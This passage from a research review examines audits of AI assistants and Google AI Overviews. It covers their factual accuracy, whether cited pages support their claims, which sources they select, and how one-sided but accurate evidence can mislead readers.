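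The judges also had a stake in the result. Their employers compete with assistants for readers, and some are suing AI companies. Coordinators at each broadcaster checked that every problem marked as significant had clear evidence behind it. This should have removed many unfair marks, though it would have been less likely to catch errors the journalists missed. The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks while they collected the answers.

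There are signs of improvement. In a similar study that the BBC ran on its own in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in 2025. That drop is too large to be chance, but the two rounds used different versions of the products, and the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories. The share of answers with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers.

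The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership-research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026.

The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study of more recent chatbots that the start-up Forum AI published in May 2026. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the figure needs an independent check.

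Even so, it doesn't necessarily conflict with the scores above 90% that Suzgun and colleagues found. If each answer made 15 independent claims, and each claim had a 97% chance of being correct, about 37% of answers would contain at least one error.

### Does the cited page contain the claim?

The EBU's figure for sources combines missing links, irrelevant links and claims that the linked page doesn't contain. Other audits focus on whether the linked page supports the claim. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check four early AI search engines and found that the citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences.

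A 2025 study of medical answers by Kevin Wu and colleagues also found many unsupported statements, but later papers give different figures for it. Suzgun and colleagues cite it as finding that 30–50% of individual statements may lack adequate support, while another paper gives 50–90%. The higher range makes more sense as the share of whole answers that are not fully supported, since one unsupported statement puts an answer in that group.

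Some links don't lead to an article. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* recounts an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link to an article about each. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an article, and 142 of those articles matched what the chatbot had written.

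The other two audits checked, on a much larger scale, whether sources supported the claims in AI Overviews. One found that a third of claims lacked support and the other found that a ninth did, so their results at first appear to conflict.

The New York Times commissioned the first test from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims. Oumi typed the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that AI Overviews were 85% accurate in the first round and 91% in the second.

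The analysis of support covered far fewer questions. Links in AI Overviews often point to a specific passage on a page, according to Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). Oumi used only the AI Overviews in which every link pointed to a specific passage that it could find, which left 1,609 for Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether the main answer was correct, and Oumi's own detector judged whether the passages supported every claim.

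| Result | AI Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, but at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Oumi calls only the first group trustworthy. By that definition, 61% of answers were not trustworthy, although the figure in Oumi's headline is 50%. Of the 4,876 individual claims in the answers, 67% had support.

The 91% and the 67% measure different things, and neither is the share of claims that are true. The 91% covers only the answer to the question asked. If the question is when a museum opened, an AI Overview that gives the right year counts as correct even if it also names the wrong architect. The 67% covers every claim, but it measures whether the cited passages support the claim, not whether the claim is true.

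Some of the errors occurred even though the AI Overview linked to a page with the correct information. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. It also said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources included a Wikipedia page that gave both years and a Facebook post that gave neither.

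A false claim can also have a source that supports it, and an audit that checks only for support would miss the error. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship he had invented. A day later, Google put him first on such a list and mentioned his made-up victory.

### How far to trust Oumi's figures

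The Times also reported that support had got worse, with 37% of correct answers not fully supported in October and 56% in February. Those percentages match Webb's figures for only the 158 questions that Oumi could check in both rounds, but Webb gives them as shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

A rise of this size is unlikely to be chance. But the 158 questions are less than 4% of the full set, and they qualified because of how Google happened to format its links, so they may not be typical of AI Overviews. In the same comparison, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers, which could easily be chance.

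The results also depend on Oumi's detector. Webb reports that a person checked its judgments on 25 accurate AI Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Finding no false positives in a sample that small would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 5%. The detector can also label claims as "inferred" or "common knowledge", and readers might not mind if those claims lacked a citation. Oumi's post about the study also advertises its tools, so the company has a commercial reason to publicise the problem. The results could still be right, but a company without a product to sell should repeat the study.

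Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected selection of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. This reasonably answers the objection about wrong answers, but if 3% of the answer key is wrong, as OpenAI estimated, those mistakes could account for up to a third of the apparent errors.

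The reply doesn't address the second objection, which is the stronger one. Both sets leave out easy questions, so neither shows how often AI Overviews are wrong in everyday searches. The Times applied the error rate to all of Google's more than five trillion searches a year and calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an AI Overview, but many don't.

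The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi did not test whether users would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. The study therefore measures the accuracy of AI Overviews, but not whether users learn more from them than from ordinary search.

### A third of claims or a ninth?

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches from the United States into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%), and for 65% of searches phrased as questions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast model split the AI Overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the AI Overview cited.

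They could check 98,020 claims in this way, and sorted them into five groups:

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., which one page gave as the time for 2025 |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but one page gives 2023 |
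| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page explains that it only loops around it |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the other 7.0%, no cited page supported or contradicted the claim.

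These groups differ greatly in how likely their claims are to be false. A contradicted claim is probably false, although the page could be wrong instead. When two sources disagree, the AI Overview may have followed the right one. Coachella tickets may well be on sale at AXS, but the cited pages don't show whether they are. Some of the 84.6% could also be false, because Xu and colleagues did not check whether the pages were accurate. The share of claims that are false could therefore be higher or lower than 11.0%.

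It also includes some claims that the researchers failed to verify because they did not collect posts from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which made up 14% of the cited links. If those posts supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so the true figure probably lies between 5.3% and the reported share.

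In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. An AI Overview could have given the right temperature at noon and failed the check because the page showed a different one that evening.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts on the claims, 20 from each group, and agreed with 98, including every verdict of "contradicted", "sources conflict" and "not addressed". They also checked the earlier step, in which the model split AI Overviews into claims, and found that it had missed about one fact in six across 100 Overviews. Nobody checked whether the missed facts had support, and they could be supported more or less often than the rest.

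The two audits differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Webb (Oumi) | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Hard trivia questions | Trending searches, about half of them on sport |
| AI Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Average number of claims in each | 3 | 13 |
| Text compared with the claims | The passages that the links point to | The full text of all cited pages |
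| Judge | Oumi's detector | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |

One likely reason for the gap is that searches find more pages on some topics than on others. Dozens of pages describe last night's game or list the Oscar winners, so an AI Overview can easily find one that contains what it writes. The year a little-known linguist married may appear on only one page, and the search may miss it.

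The amount of text checked for support probably matters as well. Suppose a link points to a paragraph about a museum's collection, and the opening year is three paragraphs further up. Oumi would count the year as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported, even if it appeared on a different cited page from the one linked beside the claim. Half the AI Overviews in their study cited eight pages or more, so support for a claim could appear in many places.

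The judges may also have applied different standards. Xu and colleagues counted the 4.4% of claims with loose support as supported. Oumi's detector has a separate label for inferred claims and may have been stricter. Running both checks on the same AI Overviews would show how much each difference contributes.

The gap nearly disappears when whole answers are compared. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of AI Overviews had support for every claim. Oumi's figure is at least 39%, since that percentage excludes incorrect answers that were fully supported. The AI Overviews for trending searches had a lower rate of unsupported claims but were about four times as long, so each had more chances to include one. The unsupported claims also tended to cluster in the same answers. If they had been spread at random, only about 22% of 13-claim answers would have been fully supported.

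Which figure is more useful depends on how a reader checks an answer. A reader who follows a link usually lands on the highlighted passage, and Oumi's figure is closer to how often that passage is enough to support the answer. The figure from Xu and colleagues is closer to what a reader would find by reading all the cited pages in full.

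## Which sources do assistants choose, and what do they leave out?

A reader who opens every page an assistant cites still sees only the pages it selected. This selection happens in several stages, most of them inside a company's systems.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Publishers allow or block the programs that collect web pages | Each site's blocking rules, but not private licensing deals |
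| Searching | The system decides whether to search and turns the question into one or more search queries | The queries, if the product displays them |
| Retrieval and ranking | A search engine returns pages in some order | Usually nothing, though auditors can run an ordinary search and compare |
| Writing | The model uses some of the retrieved text and ignores the rest | How far the answer matches the pages it cites |
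| Citation | The system attaches links to the answer | All the links |

### Before any page is retrieved

When publishers block AI crawlers, the sources that remain can be of lower quality. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research suggesting that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Publishers have a harder choice with Google. Xu and colleagues point out that, in spring 2026, the settings that restricted a page's use in AI Overviews also affected its listing in ordinary search. An audit that compares AI Overviews with ordinary search can't detect the loss of a page that is missing from both.

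An assistant may also answer without searching, or at least without showing any sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and 8.8% of the answers had no citations. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 9.4% of the resulting AI Overviews had no citations. The share was 17.6% for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Long questions explain much of this gap. Among single questions of up to 44 words, the share was 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

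Whether an assistant shows its sources can also depend on the subject. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI Overviews showed references in only 50% of their answers about Covid, compared with 92% on other subjects. An outsider can't tell whether an answer without links came from the model's memory or from pages Google chose not to list.

When an assistant does search, the wording of the query affects what it finds. Huang and colleagues cite work in which rewording a question without changing its meaning changed a system's decisions about what to retrieve. The same query can also produce different links on another day. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for searches that trended more than once and found identical links in only 0.24% of the pairs. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct links in the two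 sets combined, was 0.157. That is roughly two shared links between two sets of eight. Some of this change is reasonable, since the searches were often about developing news, but an audit run on a single day still captures only one of many possible selections.

### How far the links differ from an ordinary search

GPT-4o-mini and Google draw on different parts of the web. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 sites that each system cited most over 11,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini with search shared about 40 sites with Google's ordinary results, a Jaccard overlap of 25% (40 shared sites out of 160 different ones). AI Overviews shared about 81 sites with ordinary results, an overlap of 68%.

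Social media and reference works account for much of the difference. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the links in Google's ordinary results, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 0.1% of those from GPT-4o-mini. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with about 10% in both Google systems. GPT-4o-mini also cited news more often. The audit can't show whether OpenAI chose to exclude forums, whether the forums blocked its crawler, or whether its search engine ranked them low.

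These results may not describe ChatGPT as people now use it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, through OpenAI's interface for programmers, and it cited a median of three sources per answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the ChatGPT website and found an average of nearly 15 sources per answer.

Two services can favour similar sites overall but choose different ones for a particular question. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 25% of the sites cited in a Google AI Overview appeared among the top five links for the same search, 41% among the top ten, and 70% anywhere on the first page. The other 29.8% were not on that page, possibly because Google ran additional searches with different wording, which would find pages that the user's own query did not.

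Agnoli and colleagues measured the overlap in health in the opposite direction, so their larger figure isn't directly comparable. They found that the AI Overview cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. It therefore left out more than half of the pages a user would have seen first, even though it cited more than eight pages on average.

### Cited pages that contribute little

Huang and colleagues estimated how much of an answer came from each page it cited, which the links alone don't show. They split answers into single claims and the cited pages into blocks of about 100 words. A language model then estimated the probability that each block implied each claim. For each claim, a page received the score of its best-matching block, and the researchers averaged these scores over the whole answer. They then compared each page with the others cited in the same answer.

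In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the cited sources, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. The average cited page scored about 45%, so a typical forum page would score about 23%. Someone who saw a Reddit thread in the list of links might therefore think that the answer reflected users' experiences more than it did. (There was no comparable result for GPT-4o-mini, which hardly cited such sites.)

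Part of the gap may come from the method. A long page has more blocks, and so more chances for one of them to match a claim. In a subsample of AI Overviews, pages of under 200 words scored 22 points below average when the researchers used each page's best-matching block, but only 1 point below when they averaged over all its blocks. Forum posts are often short, so averaging might shrink their gap too.

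Missing text could also lower the scores. Xu and colleagues left Reddit out of their own checks because it is so difficult to read automatically, and so did Agnoli and colleagues. Khan Academy, an educational site where much of the content is video, had a deficit of 31 points, even larger than Reddit's, though this came from only 21 pages. Even a real deficit wouldn't prove that the answer left out anything useful, because a forum post may only repeat what a better source explains.

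Aral and colleagues looked for lost variety in a different way, by measuring how much the sentences of an AI Overview differ from one another in meaning, and how much the snippets on a page of ordinary results do. The AI Overviews were less varied in every subject, even after a model had paraphrased both kinds of text to remove differences in style. However, ten snippets can also differ because some of them are irrelevant to the question, so the result doesn't show that an AI Overview dropped a view the user needed.

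### Pages written by AI

Some of the pages that assistants cite were written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 different pages cited by the four assistants, extracted the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-generated.

The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are somewhat low compared with the overall 16% because they are shares of all the pages each assistant cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

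The 16% is probably also an underestimate. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written test texts. But in a second test, on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content, it classed 33 as human. If it missed AI-written pages at the same rate in the main sample and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 23%. This assumes that a model wrote all 105 articles. The first test is also weak evidence about false alarms on pages such as company blogs, because its human-written texts were abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles.

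An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages for errors. They also did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, which may return just as many AI-written pages. Users risk treating two sources as more independent than they are. If a model invents a detail and a website publishes it, an assistant that cites the website will give a false answer that its source supports.

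### A few large sites or many small ones?

Nearly all the AI-written pages (97%) came from outside the 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia, government sites and scientific publishers. Those 25 sites received 24% of all citations, and the assistants cited 59% of all the sites they used only once. Users who can recognise the most cited sites will therefore still see many they don't know.

Citations to news are more concentrated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations by models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9% were to news sources, and a small number of outlets received a large share of them. The cited outlets leaned liberal, and low-credibility outlets were rare. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sites than ordinary search does. The two findings are compatible, because an AI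 system's sources can lean left overall but less so than ordinary search results.

It is less clear whether AI Overviews favour large sites more than ordinary search does. In Xu and colleagues' sample, AI Overviews favoured large sites less. The five most common sites received 20% of the links in AI Overviews and 47% of those on the first page of results. For the 100 most common sites, the shares were 57% and 72%.

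Aral and colleagues, however, report that AI Overviews link more often to the web's 1,000 most popular sites and less often to small ones. They measured a site's popularity across the whole web, while Xu and colleagues counted how often it recurred in their own data, so both findings could be true if AI Overviews spread their links over a larger number of popular sites. But a figure in the supplement to Aral and colleagues' paper fits their conclusion poorly: 23.3% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the list of the million most popular, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. The mismatch may arise because these percentages count each site once, while the main result averages over searches.

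### Are the sources less credible than those in ordinary search?

Three audits of AI Overviews appear to disagree about whether their sources are more or less credible than ordinary search results. Aral and colleagues found significantly more low-credibility sites in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites, which averaged 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited for health questions were slightly worse on four of six measures and no different on the other two.

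| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 11,372 English queries, mostly from public collections, run in up to 243 countries | Trending searches in the United States | Health questions written to test chatbots |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| AI Overviews compared with | First page of ordinary results | All links on the first page, about 32 on average | Top five results, without videos |
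| What the audit rates | Websites | Websites | Individual pages |
| Sources with a rating: AI Overviews | 19% | 60% | 88% |
| Sources with a rating: ordinary results | 21% | 49% | 86% |

The result from Aral and colleagues is the hardest to interpret because it rests on only about a fifth of the sites, those rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers news and political sites. For example, a page of ordinary results might have ten links, of which the database rates two newspapers as reliable and one other site as unreliable, so a third of the rated sites are unreliable. If an AI Overview replaces one of the newspapers with an unrated university page, that share rises to half, even though the sources are no worse.

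The paper also merges the medium and low ratings into one "low credibility" category, which includes sites that are merely inconsistent. The text reports a statistically significant difference but doesn't give its size, and in a dataset of 2.8 million search results even a tiny difference can be significant.

Xu and colleagues used the PC1 score, which combines several sets of expert and public ratings for 11,520 websites. AI Overviews had the higher average score in all 19 subject categories. They also scored higher on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting, by 0.696 to 0.590. The choice of database is therefore unlikely to explain why these results conflict with those of Aral and colleagues.

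However, almost all of AI Overviews' lead seems to come from sites that PC1 covers and the alternative ratings don't. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of ratings, each time using only the sites that both PC1 and the alternative covered. On those sites, AI Overviews' lead on PC1 fell from 0.12 to less than 0.01. One alternative showed a similarly small lead for AI Overviews. The other, based on links between news sites, put ordinary results ahead by an amount that could be chance.

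Most of the original gap must therefore come from sites that these alternatives don't rate, probably social media. Facebook scores only 0.407 on PC1, and user-generated content made up about 41% of first-page links but 14% of links in AI Overviews. AI Overviews look more credible largely because they link to fewer posts and videos. The news sites they cite are about as credible as those on the first page.

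Agnoli and colleagues left videos, Reddit and Quora out of their comparison, which removed much of what had given AI Overviews the advantage. They scored each remaining page on six yes-or-no checks: whether it names a qualified author, lists references, discloses funding or conflicts of interest, shows a date, comes from a recognised medical authority, and presents itself as a supplement to seeing a doctor. The largest difference, for medical authority, was 0.19 standard deviations, conventionally a small difference. The difference for references was 0.06 and disappeared among the shorter questions.

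Commercial sites explain part of this. WebMD and Healthline made up a larger share of the pages cited in AI Overviews than of the top five results, while the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service made up a smaller share. The Cleveland Clinic's share fell from 8.0% of the top five results to 4.7% of AI Overview citations, mainly because the AI Overviews cited more pages in total. They cited its pages 1,119 times, almost as often as it appeared in the top five (1,158 times).

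The audits also compared AI Overviews with different amounts of the results page. Agnoli and colleagues compared more than eight citations with the top five results, while Xu and colleagues compared about eight citations with about 32 links. If ordinary results get worse further down the page, the first comparison would be a more demanding test for AI Overviews than the second.

Both results can therefore be right. On trending searches, AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page as a whole, and on health questions they cited slightly weaker pages than the top five results. The health result may not hold for other subjects. But the top few results are the better baseline for most people, since research cited by Agnoli and colleagues suggests that users look at only the first three to five. Google may also have improved its selection of sources. Aral and colleagues finished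 collecting data before Xu and colleagues began their audit, and Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews around that time. Testing this would require rerunning the same queries and rating the sites in the same way.

### Do better sources make answers more accurate?

Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited sites and whether those sites supported the claims. This makes sense, because a model can repeat a gossip site faithfully or misread a medical journal. An answer's accuracy should depend more on the quality of its sources, because a faithful summary of an unreliable page will often be false.

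Agnoli and colleagues tested this link with health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors have listed what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 scored the AI Overviews against these lists.

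The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the points lost on accuracy, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. The scoring lists were designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than AI Overviews, and this partly explains the low completeness score. But for 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the AI Overviews for those questions contained at least one.

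The quality of the sources was almost unrelated to these scores for accuracy and completeness. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores had a correlation of 0.10 with one group of page checks and −0.05 with the other. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the negative figure may come from consumer health sites and blogs, which often name their authors and disclose their funding but aren't necessarily right.

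Support made no difference either. The researchers used the same detector as Oumi, and it judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. One unsupported statement told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. In a sample of 100 statements, the detector recognised 76.1% of those that human coders considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. A standard correction uses these two rates to estimate the true share:

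(0.471 + 0.909 − 1)/(0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore about 57%, plus or minus roughly 12 points. The correlation between support and the doctors' criteria was 0.01. AI Overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that the model answers mostly from memory and the system then finds links that seem to fit. In that case, the citations would be weak evidence of where the answer came from. Agnoli and colleagues consider this possible but say their data can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as outdated web pages.

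Imprecise measurement could also hide a real link. If half the variation in each of two measures is noise, a true correlation of 0.20 shows up as 0.10. So the effect of source quality could be somewhat larger than it appears, but only far more noise could reduce a strong correlation between support and accuracy to 0.01.

The comparison also mixes questions of different difficulty. An assistant might find excellent sources on a rare disease and still answer poorly, but answer an easy question about a cold well from a mediocre website. That pattern would hide the benefit of good sources even if they improved every answer that used them. A better test would give one model the same questions twice, once with good pages and once with poor ones, and have doctors mark both sets of answers.

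## Can a user be misled by true statements that were chosen one-sidedly?

An assistant can cite accurate pages, summarise each correctly and still lead its user to a false conclusion. The strength of evidence depends partly on how it reached the reader. For example, three good reviews of a restaurant are weak evidence that it is good if the owner picked them out of 200.

### Ten studies, three of them reported

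Suppose ten studies have tested a treatment. Each has a 2/3 chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 1/3 chance if it doesn't. Before seeing any of them, a reader gives the treatment a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1. A positive result is twice as likely if the treatment works, so it doubles the odds, and a negative result halves them. Five of the studies are positive and five are negative, so they cancel out, and a reader who saw all ten would still give the treatment a 50% chance of working.

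An assistant describes three of the positive studies accurately and leaves out the other seven. A reader who assumes the three are a random sample doubles the odds three times, from even to 8 to 1, and ends up 89% sure that the treatment works.

A second reader knows that this assistant shows three positive studies whenever three exist. For this reader, the answer reveals only that at least three of the ten were positive. The chance of that is 1 minus the chance of none, one or two:

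- If the treatment works: 1 − (1 + 20 + 180)/59,049 = 0.997
- If it doesn't: 1 − (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520)/59,049 = 0.701

(The denominator is 3 to the power of 10.) The assistant would give the same answer for 70% of useless treatments. The odds rise only by a factor of 0.997/0.701, or 1.42, which puts the second reader's probability at 59%.

This reader ends up at 59% rather than 50%, because the assistant could have given the same answer for any record with three to ten positive results. Of all the treatments for which the assistant shows three positive studies, 59% work, so this reader's estimate is well calibrated and the first reader's 89% is too high.

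The example adapts a coin puzzle that Yudkowsky (2007) set in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. Someone flips a biased coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the chance of a bias towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The same is true of the three studies:

| How the assistant chooses | Change in the odds | Belief after three positive studies |
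|---|---|---|
| Three of the ten at random | × 8 | 89% |
| Three positive ones whenever three exist | × 1.42 | 59% |
| Every positive one | ÷ 16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, three positive studies mean that the other seven were negative. (With the record in the example, this assistant would have shown five.)

Evidence for a claim can even count against it. The assistant shows three positive studies whenever it can, so if it shows only two, the other eight must be negative, and the reader's confidence in the claim should drop from 50% to 1.5%. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses this reasoning to explain why people sometimes become surer of a view after hearing an argument against it. If they assume they have heard the other side's best argument and it is weak, they have reason to be more confident in their own view.

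This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can dismiss an unwelcome argument as filtered. Yudkowsky warns that people who care about a dispute usually know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to imagine further ones, and the unwelcome fact still counts. Allowing for unheard arguments is meant for people who are hearing one side of an unfamiliar subject, and people often ask an assistant because a subject is unfamiliar.

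### What a reader would need to know

In some markets, buyers can correct for one-sided disclosure without being told how sellers choose what to disclose. In 1981, the economist Paul Milgrom modelled a seller who can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose products vary in quality from 1 to 10, and each seller can either prove their product's quality or stay silent. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average products, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then infer that the remaining silent sellers had products rated 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would disclose too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

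Buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news because they know that the seller has the information, could prove it at no cost and wants to look good. An assistant's user doesn't know any of these things about the assistant, whose search may have missed the other seven studies. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise with each point a one-sided speaker makes and drop when the speaker stops, because the speaker has evidently run out. But an assistant that stops after three studies may only have reached its usual answer length.

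To make the correction, the user would need to know how many studies exist. If there are only three and all are positive, 89% is right. If the assistant shows three positive studies whenever it can, the right figure is 79% when there are five studies, 59% when there are ten and just over 50% when there are twenty. The user would also need to know whether the assistant would have mentioned a negative study, and whether its choice changes with the wording of the question or the opinions the user has expressed. A list of links provides none of this information. Experience with one assistant is also a poor guide to another, because Huang and colleagues found that they draw on different sources.

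An assistant could make the correction unnecessary by stating that it found ten trials, five of them positive. This works only if the published record is complete. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that journals underreport studies that find no effect, and that language models may not adjust for this as trained experts do. If journals had published all five positive trials but only two of the negative ones, an assistant that reported all seven would again leave its reader at 89%.

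### The wording of the question

People's beliefs affect what they search for. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for their views on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned to one side, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In a second study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they believed.

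The researchers then randomly assigned people search terms such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". After people searched Google, their beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned term on all six topics. Another group saw identical results under different search terms and showed no difference in beliefs, so the difference in the first group came from the results.

ChatGPT-3.5's answers had a similar effect on 774 people, even though the answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view. The two opposing terms left people's beliefs about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. With Google, the gaps on those topics were 0.54, 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations, so neither system consistently produced the larger gap.

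*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the tone of Google's AI Overviews did not significantly follow the tone of the question. The audit used yes-or-no questions about pregnancy and baby care, each worded in three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?" and whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for them. For 118 questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview, and annotators judged whether each of the 354 answers mainly discussed benefits, mainly discussed harms or was neutral. Two earlier studies had reported that the tone of the answer did follow the tone of the question, but they had not compared versions of the same question.

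This result doesn't rule out a small effect. If wording made no difference, an association at least this strong would still turn up about 8% of the time. The statistical test also pooled all the answers instead of comparing the three versions of each question, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

The two findings are compatible because the questions differ. "Is juice unsafe for infants?" calls for a yes-or-no answer, and Hu and colleagues suggest that doctors largely agree on many such questions. "Nuclear energy is bad" invites material on one side of an open dispute. A request for the benefits of caffeine is even more one-sided, since a list of benefits answers it correctly and completely.

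Wording did affect how often Google showed an AI Overview, which appeared for 76% of the "safe" versions and 87% of the "unsafe" ones. In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but not shown. These were less relevant to the question than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Hiding them may well have helped users, but users can't see that Google did so.

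### One-sided questions in a conversation

People seem to express their opinions more when they chat with an assistant than when they type keywords into a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as universal health care or student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic.

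The researchers measured bias as the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that opposed it. Someone with three favourable queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that showed links. People in the chatbot groups made only about three and a half queries each, so their bias amounts to roughly one extra favourable query for every two people.

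Attitudes barely changed in any of the three groups, and their essays were equally one-sided. The groups differed afterwards, when everyone read one new article on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used the search engine agreed with the article that supported their view 0.8 points more than with the other one. In the chatbot groups, the gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as polarisation, but they measured these reactions only once, so the finding depends on the groups, of about 40 people each, having been alike at the start.

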